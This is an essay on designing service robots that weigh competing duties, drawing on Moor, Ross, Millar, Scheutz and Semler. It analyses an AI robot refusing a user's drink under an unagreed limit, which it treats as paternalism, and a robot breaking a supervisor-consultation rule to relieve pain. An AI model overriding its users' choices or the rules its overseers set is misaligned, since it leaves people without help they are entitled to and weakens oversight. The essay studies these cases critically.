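# Service robots as moral proxies: designing machines that weigh competing duties in real time

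## What service robots decide, and the ideas needed to discuss it

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as carrying trays around a hospital, cleaning an airport floor or reminding someone at home to drink water. In an ordinary day, it makes choices that a nurse, a relative or the user would otherwise make. When a robot's choice settles a moral question on someone else's behalf, the robot serves as a moral proxy, a term that also applies to people. Designing such a robot means working out in advance, in a form that software can use, what it should do when the people around it need different things.

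Suppose a robot in a care home is carrying hot soup to a resident who has been waiting twenty minutes for lunch. A second resident, out without her walking frame, stumbles in the corridor ahead and grabs the handrail. A third calls for help from a side room, but the robot cannot tell why. The only nurse on the floor is busy with someone else behind a closed door.

The robot can carry on and bring the first resident a hot lunch. It can go to the woman at the rail, either still holding a bowl of scalding liquid or after taking several seconds to put it down. It can go to the caller, who may be on the floor or may want the television channel changed. It can page the nurse, which would take attention away from whoever is behind the door. Or it can stop. Stopping also favours some people over others. It leaves the woman with only the handrail for support and the caller unanswered, and a stationary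 robot may block the nurse's way. It benefits those who needed nothing from the robot, and the manufacturer, who would have to answer for a scald. Somebody in an office chose that default, probably months earlier, without these residents in mind.

### The robots at work in late 2026

Some of the best-known robots on the market would never face this choice. NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, could not pick up the bowl. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that it cannot handle hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Simpler machines already do the carrying. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and that 47%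 of them went into transport and logistics. Only about 7,000 of the robots sold were full-size humanoids, and most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a remote operator. The federation's figures cover 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher.

Service robots are being tested in care homes and day centres. At an eldercare centre in Beijing, a delivery robot takes trays of braised pork into the dining area. The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’* reports that operators there have deployed 43 robots and withdrawn about ten for changes after users' feedback. A wheeled humanoid at a Shenzhen nursing home delivers necessities to residents' rooms and folds clothes, according to Global Times' *How large is China’s companion robot market?*. In Japan, the care-home operator Charm Care has agreed to buy ¥300 million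 of shares in a humanoid start-up, which announced the deal in APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

Some service robots decide much more for themselves than others. In Durham, New Hampshire, a university laboratory runs a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia, and the robot prompts him to exercise, eat, take his medicine and wash. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a programmed care protocol, posted on the couple's wall, that covers these prompts. The robot uses cameras and household sensors to work out where it is and who is in the room, but people decided most of what it does for Brian in advance.

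ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion for older people who live alone, has more latitude. It starts conversations and makes suggestions unprompted, and it can alert a caregiver when its user feels unwell. It cannot access financial data, even if the user tells it to. These details come from *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a study of the ethical guidance that ElliQ's developers wrote for themselves. Two of the study's authors work for the company, so it is a better source on what the developers intended than on how the robot behaves in people's homes.

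At NEO's launch, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised a different split of the work. The robot would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself, and a 1X employee would guide it remotely through chores it did not know. The owner has to schedule each of these sessions and then admit the employee by voice or phone, and 1X blocks cooking altogether at first, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* from the Czech technology site SMARTmania. During a session, the employee makes the judgements through a headset. Humanoids working without human guidance are improving but unreliable. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of trials of tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 homes they had not encountered before, compared with 9% for a version without the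 company's dataset of human behaviour.

Some operators would prefer that robots make no important decisions. Andy Seet, chief operating officer of a Singapore eldercare agency, says in The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* that its robots are not meant to replace staff in supervision or decision-making. This limit is fairly easy to keep with Lovot, one of the two models in the study, a knee-high robot that makes baby noises and is meant to be hugged. It is much harder to keep with a delivery robot, because choosing the order of deliveries means deciding who waits.

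### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own choices are morally acceptable. It differs from the ethics of how people use machines, which covers whether a care home's managers may cut its night staff after buying robots, and whether a daughter may watch her father through the robot's camera. Whether the robot should abandon the soup is a question of machine ethics because it concerns the robot's own behaviour, and someone has to answer it in the design. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) drew much the same distinction between what people do with computers and what the machines themselves do. They also asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid when that delays its owner's task, and whether the owner should control the setting.

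Ordinary product safety engineering is not enough for service robots. Allen and colleagues compare the robot with a toaster. If a toaster catches fire, its designers may be to blame but the toaster is not, and ordinary safety engineering deals with toasters well enough. A robot that moves freely among people can do harm while every part works as intended, so to minimise harm it has to take account of consequences when it selects an action. Engineers also cannot foresee every case, since separate teams build the parts and often nobody can predict how the whole system will respond to something new. Closer supervision would not help much, because, as Anderson and Anderson point out in *Machine Ethics*, people who micromanaged such machines would lose the benefit of having them.

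None of this requires a view on whether a machine can really be moral. Allen and colleagues set that question aside and ask only how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. The usual scheme for sorting machines by how much ethics they contain comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains it for general readers.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the demand for exploited children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield gives the example of a robot that halts when it detects someone walking in front of it. Its designers did all the moral reasoning, and the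 robot only carries out the response they chose. The Marquises' robot seems to be an implicit ethical agent too. It gives its washing prompts only after Brian has gone into the bathroom, apparently because someone at the laboratory programmed it to be tactful.

An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a range of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Winfield claims that one of his own robots is an explicit ethical agent. It simulates each of its possible next actions, estimates the consequences and chooses by rules for minimising harm. A full ethical agent also makes such judgements, but has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will as well. Moor's example is a normal adult human. Robots of this kind are found only in fiction, perhaps including Andrew in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial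 Man", who wants the law to recognise him as human.

The boundaries between these kinds of agent are less clear than the list implies. Winfield calls his machine an "ethical zombie" because it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Yet Moor thinks that asking for justifications is probably the most credible way to assess a robot's ethical competence, and the one robot here with a claim to be explicit could not give any. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the paper, Moor (2007) had already allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all.

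The scheme is still useful for design because it separates a robot that has a fixed response to the corridor situation from one that compares its options there. Moor wants builders to aim for explicit agents and not settle for implicit ones, though he concedes that the most serious objection is that machines lack common sense. Since he wrote, the large language models in ElliQ and NEO have supplied a fair amount of common sense. But a robot can have the information that soup scalds and old people break hips, and still have no procedure for weighing one risk against the other.

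### Duties that can give way

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave one account of the duties such a procedure would have to respect. A prima facie duty, in his sense, holds unless a weightier duty in the situation overrides it. Ross listed keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not doing harm. "Prima facie" is Latin for "at first sight", and Ross worried that the phrase would mislead, since an overridden duty is still real.

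Several of these duties apply in the corridor. The robot has in effect promised someone lunch, it ought not to scald anybody, and it could help at the handrail. Always leaving the same caller until last is also somewhat unfair.

An absolute rule, by contrast, holds in all circumstances. Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. If two residents are in danger and the robot can reach only one, it breaks the law whichever one it helps. Moor adds that a robot following the law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or interfere with its owner's plans because they carry some risk. Under Ross's scheme, one duty gives way to the other, and the robot does no wrong by setting it aside. The overridden duty still creates an obligation to make amends, so the resident whose soup went cold is still owed lunch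 and probably an apology.

The other contrast is with theories that tell an agent to maximise a single good. Hedonistic act utilitarianism, the simplest of them, reduces to arithmetic. For each available action, take every person affected and multiply the intensity of the pleasure or pain by how long it lasts and how likely it is, then add up the results:

Value of an action = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected

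The right action is the one with the highest total. A computer can easily find it if someone supplies the numbers, and the answer will often be sensible when one resident may be about to break a hip. Ross's objection concerns cases where the totals are close. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. The formula requires breaking the promise. Ross thought it clear that this need not be our duty, because a promise matters apart from the good it does. A robot that followed the formula would abandon a soup delivery whenever another resident would benefit very slightly more from its company, so residents could not rely on it to bring their food.

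Ross's theory has no fixed ranking of duties and no formula for weighing them, which is a bigger problem for a programmer than for a philosopher. In hard cases, Ross relies on considered judgement. People more or less manage with that, but a robot needs something it can compute. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson tried to supply this with an eldercare robot that ranks its actions by duty.

### Deciding for someone else

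Ross's duties fall on whoever is acting. A care robot acts for other people, and medicine has a well-developed model of this in the healthcare proxy, a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who no longer can. Often the patient has named the proxy in a document signed in advance. The philosopher Jason Millar has argued that a device can be a proxy in a similar sense when its design settles a moral question for its user.

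Two standards govern what a healthcare proxy should do. Under substituted judgment, the proxy decides as the patient would have, based on what the patient said and valued, even if the proxy thinks the choice foolish. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses whatever would do the patient most good. American practice generally puts substituted judgment first and falls back on best interests when nobody knows enough about what the patient wanted. The two standards can conflict even over small decisions. For example, a resident with heart failure may have salted his soup for seventy years and now be too confused to discuss it. A proxy using substituted judgment would probably bring him the salt, while one using best interests might withhold it.

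ElliQ's developers wrote a code of ethics, reproduced by Berlinger and colleagues, which states that the AI should always act in the user's best interest and that the user's wishes should govern its unprompted suggestions "when possible". An engineer cannot work out from those two commitments what ElliQ should do when a user wants to skip her walk every day. In practice, ElliQ promotes a family caregiver's goal only if the user agrees to it, whereas health professionals connected to the system can set medication instructions and appointment reminders themselves.

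The medical model does not fit robots perfectly. A healthcare proxy usually takes over when the patient has lost the capacity to decide, but many of the people in front of a service robot can still decide for themselves. Being good at a decision does not give the robot authority over it. In Moor's example, a robot might be competent to choose what a woman should eat next, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. A healthcare proxy also answers for a single patient and often has hours or days to think, while the robot in the corridor has three residents to consider and a few seconds to decide.

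### What the designer has to settle

A proxy decides on behalf of a person or body, usually called the principal, and it is often unclear who a service robot's principal is. Brenda Marquis wrote the email that led to the robot in her home, Brian gets the reminders, and a university laboratory runs the machine. In a care home, the candidates include the resident who ordered the soup, the nurse in charge of the shift and the company that owns the building. A robot that serves the resident keeps walking, but one that serves the home may turn back because the home owes care to all three.

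The designer must also decide what the robot must never do, no matter who asks. ElliQ's ban on financial data and 1X's initial block on cooking are examples. Such rules are quick to apply and fairly easy to check, but they also apply in cases their designers did not foresee. NEO's owners can mark rooms as off limits, and SMARTmania notes that the robot will then not clean a bathroom marked this way. Presumably it also would not enter that bathroom to help someone who had fallen.

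The robot must still weigh the options that remain permitted. Suppose the designers have settled that it acts for the home and must never carry hot liquid towards a person who is unsteady on her feet. It may still put the bowl down and offer the woman an arm, go to the caller, or stay where it is and page the nurse. Each option serves a real duty, and the robot has to rank them before she loses her grip on the rail.

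## Deciding whether the robot is a tool, a proxy or a moral agent

Before anyone programs that ranking, the designer has to decide whether the robot is a tool, a moral proxy or a moral agent, because this limits both what the robot may decide and what its makers may claim about it. A tool should respond to the situation in the corridor in a way that some person fixed beforehand, such as stopping and paging the nurse, and its makers can call it safe but not ethical. A moral proxy may choose between the residents, as long as its makers can say whose decision it is carrying out. If the robot is a moral agent, the choice is its own, and a care home might reasonably ask whether the manufacturer is still responsible for that choice.

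### Millar's defibrillator

The idea of a device as a proxy comes from *Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015), which starts by rejecting technological neutrality. This view, popularly expressed as "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", is that artefacts are mere tools and that only the people who design and use them can be judged morally.

Millar's counterexample is the implanted cardiac defibrillator, a small device with leads fixed to the heart and a processor that monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane, a fictional patient whose story Millar adapted from first-person accounts, agrees to have one after a heart attack. Three years later, in a meeting at work, she feels light-headed and then gets a jolt like a horse's kick in the chest, followed by several more. At the hospital she learns that the device delivered seven series of shocks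 and, according to her doctors, performed perfectly.

Without the defibrillator, other people would have to decide whether to resuscitate Jane. Someone would have to call an ambulance, and paramedics would have to assess her, perhaps without knowing her history. The decision is moral as well as medical, because a patient may have chosen not to be resuscitated. With the device in place, nobody in the room has to make that decision. The defibrillator tries to resuscitate her if it is active and does nothing if it has been deactivated, which is consistent with a do-not-resuscitate order.

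Jane has therefore delegated both the decision and the physical attempt. The attempt needs leads, a power source and algorithms, but the decision needs only a switch. Whoever set the switch has already answered the moral question, and the device will apply that answer every time it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. In a hospital, a person who answers that question for a patient is her proxy. Millar concludes that the defibrillator is also a proxy, acting on behalf of whoever chose its setting. That person may not be Jane, who has no direct way to turn it off.

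Millar argues that designers can treat a device as if it were a proxy while staying agnostic about what it really is. This is his reply to the objection that defibrillators, unlike proxies, have no minds. He wants engineers to notice that a setting can help or harm someone morally, and the comparison only has to be accurate about the setting to do that. In his doctoral thesis, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, he calls the technological proxy a "useful metaphor" that lets designers borrow the norms of bioethics. He also suggests that a device might be a better proxy than a relative, because an ideal proxy makes no decisions and only passes on what the patient would want, while a relative's own feelings tend to interfere.

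The "as if" treatment seems to be enough for the defibrillator, because the argument depends on the switch having two positions and on somebody knowing what each will do to Jane, not on what goes on inside the device. The soup robot has no setting that corresponds to leaving the woman at the rail. Its designers may have chosen weights for the risk of a fall and for a promised lunch, along with a threshold for paging the nurse, and the robot combines these with whatever its cameras detect. Probably nobody has considered the resulting choice before the robot makes it.

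Millar's argument shows that this choice is somebody's answer only if we add the premise that people who set a procedure are also responsible for the cases it later settles. This premise is plausible, since most people would accept it for people who write hospital protocols. It becomes less plausible as the procedure gets harder to predict, and it is weakest for a robot whose behaviour comes from a large trained model that no one can read like a list of settings.

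The ideal of passing on someone's wishes is also hard to apply in the corridor. A designer can draw on bioethics for finding out what each resident wants and respecting it, but will find less guidance there on how to combine the wishes of three people when the robot can serve only one.

The word "proxy" may also be too broad. A fire door that someone has set to close quickly favours fire safety over residents with walking frames, and Millar's reasoning seems to make it a proxy as well. Brey (2014) offers the more modest term "moral factors" as an alternative to calling artefacts agents, meaning that they play a role in the moral outcomes of an arrangement of people and equipment. "Factor" describes the fire door well. For a service robot, "proxy" is more useful because it makes the designer ask whose decision the robot is carrying out.

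### Two arguments for calling it an agent

A robot can count as a moral agent if moral agency is defined without reference to minds, as the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders did in 2004. According to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Floridi and Sanders define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. They call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define moral agency as the capacity to perform such actions.

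The soup robot passes this test easily. It senses the corridor, moves without a person steering it, could learn better routes, and can scald someone. Many other machines presumably would pass too. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, the philosopher Jen Semler (2025) calls such accounts highly revisionary, and that seems fair. The definition identifies machines whose behaviour deserves moral attention, but it leaves open most of what people want to know when they ask whether something is a moral agent, above all whether it can deserve blame.

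The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, bases his argument on harm instead. Robots work among people in places where unplanned situations keep arising, so their designers' precautions will sometimes fail. His examples are hypothetical and mostly minor. In one, a cat sprains its ankle jumping off a robot vacuum cleaner that has started up beneath it. In another, a warehouse robot's obstacle avoidance makes it stop abruptly when a worker comes close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. Scheutz thinks that banning autonomous robots is unrealistic, and that the only other way to minimise harm is to build robots that can detect morally charged situations and resolve them much as people do.

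He also explains why a few extra rules would not be enough. If engineers give the robot a list of impermissible actions to avoid, it may do nothing, which can also be wrong. They can add doing nothing to the list, but then in some situations every option will be impermissible. The robot could then choose the action it calculates to have the highest utility, but that calculation may count battery charge and leave out how bad each wrong is, so the robot might decline to carry a badly wounded person to hospital because of the energy it would use. If the engineers include how bad each wrong is, the robot has to quantify harms to people it knows little about, and do so in time to act.

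In Scheutz's eldercare example, a largely immobile patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks a robot for medication. The robot has to consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. It has information that the drug would do no harm. It can either break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. A human carer would probably consider how bad the pain was and whether she could justify her decision to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz wants robots to reason in a similar way, using explicit obligations, norms and values.

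Scheutz's examples support less than he concludes. The vacuum cleaner hurt the cat because it had not detected the cat, and moral reasoning would not have helped it do so. A care home can also use autonomous robots for fewer things, without either banning them or making them morally competent. The medication case is harder to dismiss because the robot has the relevant facts but no way to choose, so it does need moral competence. But a robot could weigh the rule against the person's pain while its makers kept all the responsibility, so Scheutz's argument does not require it to be a moral agent in any fuller sense. He concedes that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of.

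### Keeping the robot tethered to people

People who call the robot a tool are mostly worried about responsibility. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller's 2008 argument that designers should keep responsibility "tethered to humans". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson similarly argues that because people will own robots and are responsible for their existence and abilities, designers should deliberately avoid making robots moral agents.

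Others object to the word "moral" itself. The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls it a linguistic Trojan horse because it smuggles in human concepts that have no part in how a computer works. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that the word encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them, which could help sales but deceives the user. This is a serious worry for somebody who lives alone and talks to a robot all day.

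Tethering responsibility for a machine to people does not imply that technology is neutral, because the tether has a point only if the machine's behaviour matters morally. Millar's proxies are tethered too, since each acts for whoever chose its setting. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to *Responses*, reads Johnson as objecting to machines as full, responsible moral agents, but as leaving room for "autonomous tools" that act within moral constraints chosen by people. If he is right, a tool may weigh duties, and the tool and proxy views differ fairly little. Calling the robot a proxy adds an obligation to say on whose behalf it weighs them.

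### The reasons for building moral machines, and the replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins support the tool view by examining seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents, and they find all seven inadequate. They define these agents as robots that reason about moral matters beyond safety without real-time human input. *Responses* contains separately written answers from eight contributors, including Winfield and both Andersons. The contributors disagree with one another on several points.

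Some machine ethicists have argued that moral machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people without anyone expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that monitors emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the human operator. Winfield agrees with them that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable.

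Fossa replies that Corti is a support system and so proves little. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, handing the whole task to a machine hands over that judgement too. Designers could program the machine to stop whenever it needs to make such a judgement, but he expects this would make it much less appealing. Delivery robots that choose their own order of stops are an example.

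Scheutz would give robots moral reasoning to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody had proposed moral reasoning to make either safe. If the aim is to stop robots from hurting people, they want makers to call the result a safe robot. Fossa's counterexample is a patient who is weak but of sound judgement and decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without hurting her is safe, but arguably it wrongs her.

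The Andersons describe the reverse case, in which a robot looking after a small child pushes him over to keep him from running in front of a speeding car. The robot harms him slightly but does the right thing. Whether an action is safe therefore doesn't settle whether it is right, and a designer who answers only the safety questions leaves some moral ones open. The criticism still applies to any company that advertises a robot as ethical because it stops in time.

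Another reason for giving robots ethics is complexity, since Allen and colleagues argue that engineers cannot foresee every case. The critics would restrict the robot's setting instead. Even the designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this does no harm because the program can only play Go. Erica Neely, another contributor, doubts that restriction will work for general-purpose machines, which must handle all sorts of situations. Winfield rejects the argument from complexity altogether, because every robot is somewhat unpredictable in a world with people in it. Restriction clearly works for some hazards, such as cooking, which 1X blocks, but it cannot do much about the corridor, because any care home has people who stumble.

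Researchers dispute the claim that moral machines would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. Trust in the algorithm requires opening it to scrutiny, trust in the designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires standards and certificates. A robot with no moral reasoning could meet all of these requirements. The Andersons reply that their own robots act on an explicit principle that can be examined and given as the justification for an action.

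Winfield is also sceptical, and pointed out in 2019 that nobody had tested the claim in field trials. He would like an elderly user to be able to ask her robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. A robot with a handful of fixed responses could give one, so explanation may matter more to trust than moral reasoning does.

Preventing misuse is a weaker reason still, and Neely calls it a pretty bad one. The critics' example is an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it may damage the person's health, but refusing restricts their freedom, and it is not obvious which would be misuse. Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If the person agreed to have a robot that looks after their health, it should probably refuse. If the robot is just an extra pair of hands, it should bring the wine, much as a grabbing tool picks up whatever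 its owner reaches for. She qualifies the case of the health robot, since patients have a right to refuse treatment, and the harm to health may hardly matter for someone in palliative care. Her approach is useful to designers because it moves the question from when the person makes a request to when they accept the robot and its purpose.

Winfield adds that ethical robots themselves create a risk of misuse. He and Dieter Vanderelst showed that a very small change to an ethical robot's program could make it competitive or aggressive. He considers such robots unusually vulnerable because the rules that govern their conduct sit in one small part of the code, where a malicious hacker or an accident could do great damage. The warning applies to a proxy that weighs duties as much as to a moral agent, and it is a good reason to keep the robot's basic safety limits where its ethical rules cannot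 affect them.

Some writers have hoped for machines that reason about morality better than people do, without bias, tiredness or favouritism. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" requires a standard, and that every theory of how people come to know moral truths faces serious objections. The Andersons would let machines act alone only where there is a consensus on the right behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who hand over their moral decisions will lose the skill of making them, but Neely points out that she owns a calculator and still does some arithmetic herself.

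Winfield's team gave a simple ethical robot a balanced dilemma, and he concluded from the experiments that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve dilemmas better than people. A care home robot only needs to behave acceptably when all the nurses are busy, which doesn't require it to reason better than they do.

The last reason is that building moral machines will teach people about morality. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, people's moral reasoning depends on emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history, and has little to do with the ethical theories that a programmer might use. Winfield answers by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, "what I cannot create, I do not understand", and says that even very simple models have given him insights. He may well be right, but this only justifies building the machines in a laboratory, not putting one in a resident's room.

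Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. In 2019, Winfield thought this premature because the only explicitly ethical robots were a handful of laboratory prototypes. It looks less premature now that companies sell home robots that run on language models. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and hardly anyone in the exchange argues for selling a robot that would be held responsible for its own actions. All eight contributors defend the research, but Winfield doubts that it is wise to use such machines in the real world, and the Andersons want to blame a machine's unethical behaviour on the people who designed and built it.

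### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

Semler asks whether a machine could be a moral agent in the ordinary, demanding sense, as something that acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does. Many philosophers say no, because machines are not conscious. Kenneth Himma, for example, holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". The consciousness at issue is phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be in a given state. A robot with heat sensors may withdraw its arm from a hot stove, but it feels no pain if it lacks phenomenal consciousness.

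Semler goes through four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that a machine could have each of them without feeling anything. The first is intentional action, which depends on beliefs, desires and intentions. Even in people, many of these involve no feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport to Zurich for that reason, without any accompanying sensation. The second is a grasp of moral concepts. A being that has never felt pain lacks part of the concept, but it can still understand that those in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. People rely on this outside understanding whenever they think about someone else's pain.

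The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. The agent has to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and act differently when they change. The fourth is moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to a similar case. Semler's example is that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

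Véliz can answer this last example, because she argues that an agent needs at least some sense of pleasure and pain to be morally competent, and people who think about octopuses have felt pain themselves. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative, but she thinks she has shifted the burden of proof to those who say that feeling is essential. She also accepts that her argument will not persuade anyone whose theory of responsibility is based on emotions. This is a substantial exception because praise and blame are hard to separate from guilt and resentment.

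Semler's distinction between responding to reasons and understanding them matters for the design of service robots. She describes someone who recognises moral reasons, gives each a weight and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a rulebook, without understanding them. A robot that ranks its actions by duty could fit this description. It might go to the woman at the rail every time and still not be a moral agent on her account.

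In Byford and Semler (2026), *Moral Agents with Jen Semler*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025, Semler says that no existing AI system is even close to being a moral agent, and that the only sure way she knows of making one is to raise a child. Models have become much more capable since then, but she is asking whether a system acts for moral reasons, which good answers alone would not show. In the meantime, she thinks companies can either deploy their systems anyway and accept the harms, or scale them back so that they do not operate on their own in work that calls for moral decisions. She thinks such work is very common.

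Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* that even a genuine artificial moral agent should not make every decision. A patient has no moral reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors to the other, but a machine without consciousness would differ from both because it would feel no emotions and could not be wronged. Semler thinks this difference matters when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility. Care homes face many decisions like this, such as whether to tell a confused resident again that her husband has died. A very capable robot might choose the right words, but there is still a case for leaving the decision to someone who can feel sorry for her.

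### What each answer permits in a design

If the designers call the robot a tool in the strict sense, it may carry out only the responses that people have fixed and must hand everything else to a person. In the corridor, it would put down the soup, stop and page the nurse. Its makers may advertise it as safe, and they can test that claim in fairly ordinary ways. But the nurse will get a lot of pages, and stopping still favours some residents over others. That favouritism is easy to overlook when the robot is called a tool, because people don't think of tools as making choices.

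As a proxy, the robot may go to the woman at the rail without asking, using weights and limits that people have set. Its designers also need to list the moral questions they expect the robot to settle, record who chose each answer, and give that person a way to change it. If nobody has answered a question, the robot should refer it to a person or take the fallback action set for cases where its procedure gives no result. The makers may say that the robot applies somebody's priorities, but not that it understands them.

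Calling the robot an agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense lets people describe its conduct as good or bad, but gives it no further authority. An agent in Semler's sense could also set aside an instruction it judged wrong, as a human carer might with the pain medication, and its makers could say that it shared the responsibility. No service robot on the market has given anyone grounds for calling it an agent in Semler's sense.

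Proxy is the best of the three categories for a robot that has to choose between people. A proxy can weigh duties, as Scheutz's medication case requires, while people remain responsible, as Johnson and Miller want. But this works only if the designers can say whose proxy the robot is.

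## Choosing whom the robot acts for and who answers for it

It can be hard to say whose proxy a robot is even when it has only one user. Millar's *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* describes the hypothetical case of Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone and has broken her pelvis and an arm in a fall. Her healthcare team suggests that she rent C-bot, a care robot that cleans, helps with washing and dressing, and fetches packaged meals and drinks, so that she can leave hospital much earlier. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. When C-bot calculates that she has passed the limit in its alcohol safety profile, it refuses to bring another drink and tells her that it has cut her off for her own safety.

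### Whose judgement C-bot carries out

The refusal expresses the judgement of C-bot's designers, who set the limit. They worry that Mia will hurt herself, some of them think nobody should drink that much, and they may be legally liable if she comes to harm on alcohol that their robot served. C-bot mentions only her safety when it explains the refusal. Nobody asked Mia about the limit, and it does not quite match the judgement of her healthcare team, who want to balance letting her live her normal life, heavy drinking included, with restricting alcohol so that she heals.

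Millar calls this paternalism, or deciding for other people what is best for them. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made even end-of-life decisions for their patients. The medical profession has since rejected the practice on ethical grounds, and Millar sees little reason to accept it from designers.

He accepts some paternalism. Once a patient in intensive care has consented to a course of treatment, the nurse can choose and give drugs within the standard of care without asking again. If the course of treatment changes, someone has to consult the patient or her proxy. By this standard, C-bot may decide for itself when to clean the kitchen. If Mia had agreed to a drinking limit before she went home, it could arguably enforce that too, which would fit Neely's view of the fourth glass of wine. But she accepted the robot so she could leave hospital, and learned about the limit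 when she reached it.

Even a prior agreement might not settle what Mia wants. She might agree to a limit while sober and demand another drink that evening. A proxy that tries to decide as she would must then choose between the two wishes, and a person who knows she has a drinking problem may well want the robot to follow the earlier one.

The public seems not to regard such decisions as part of an engineer's job, at least for cars, though engineers themselves may. The Open Roboethics initiative, which surveys people online about robots, asked about the "tunnel problem", in which a self-driving car must either hit a child who has tripped in the road or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Of those who answered, 77% said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide what the car should do.

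This is weak evidence about C-bot. The question concerned a choice between two deaths, and an online poll about cars may not reflect the views of people who need care. The respondents were also almost evenly split on whether users or lawmakers should decide instead, so many did not want the passenger to choose. Millar warns that even if 99% of users preferred to sacrifice the child, designers would not gain the authority to build that answer into the car. By the same reasoning, a majority cannot take that authority away, so the 77% figure is better evidence of what customers expect than of what designers may do.

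### Millar's design tool

Millar drafted a twelve-part form to help designers notice such decisions before a product reaches homes, and filled it in for C-bot. On the form, designers describe the robot and one user's experience of it, and name the feature that causes the problem. For C-bot this is the "regulated substance dispensing logic", which also covers tobacco and prescription medicines. They then list their own reasons for restricting the user, the harms and benefits to her, and what other people with a stake want, preferably after asking them.

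Next they imagine a human doing the robot's job. A hospital nurse will accommodate a patient's request for alcohol as long as drinking does not do more harm than good. A personal carer generally leaves such choices to the person in their care. Millar thinks the carer is the better model for C-bot because Mia is in her own home.

The form then offers four degrees of user control. At the lowest, designers or experts set the robot's behaviour and tell the user very little about it. At the second, they set it but explain it in detail. At the third, the user sets it in consultation with experts, and at the highest, the user sets it alone. The designers have to say which of these are acceptable and why, and they should look more closely at features that could do more harm.

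Millar concludes that Mia should at least be able to set C-bot's limit in consultation with experts, and that letting her set it alone is also acceptable. To protect the manufacturer, C-bot could first ask her to perform a task as demanding as getting up and fetching a drink would normally be, and refuse if she were too drunk to manage it.

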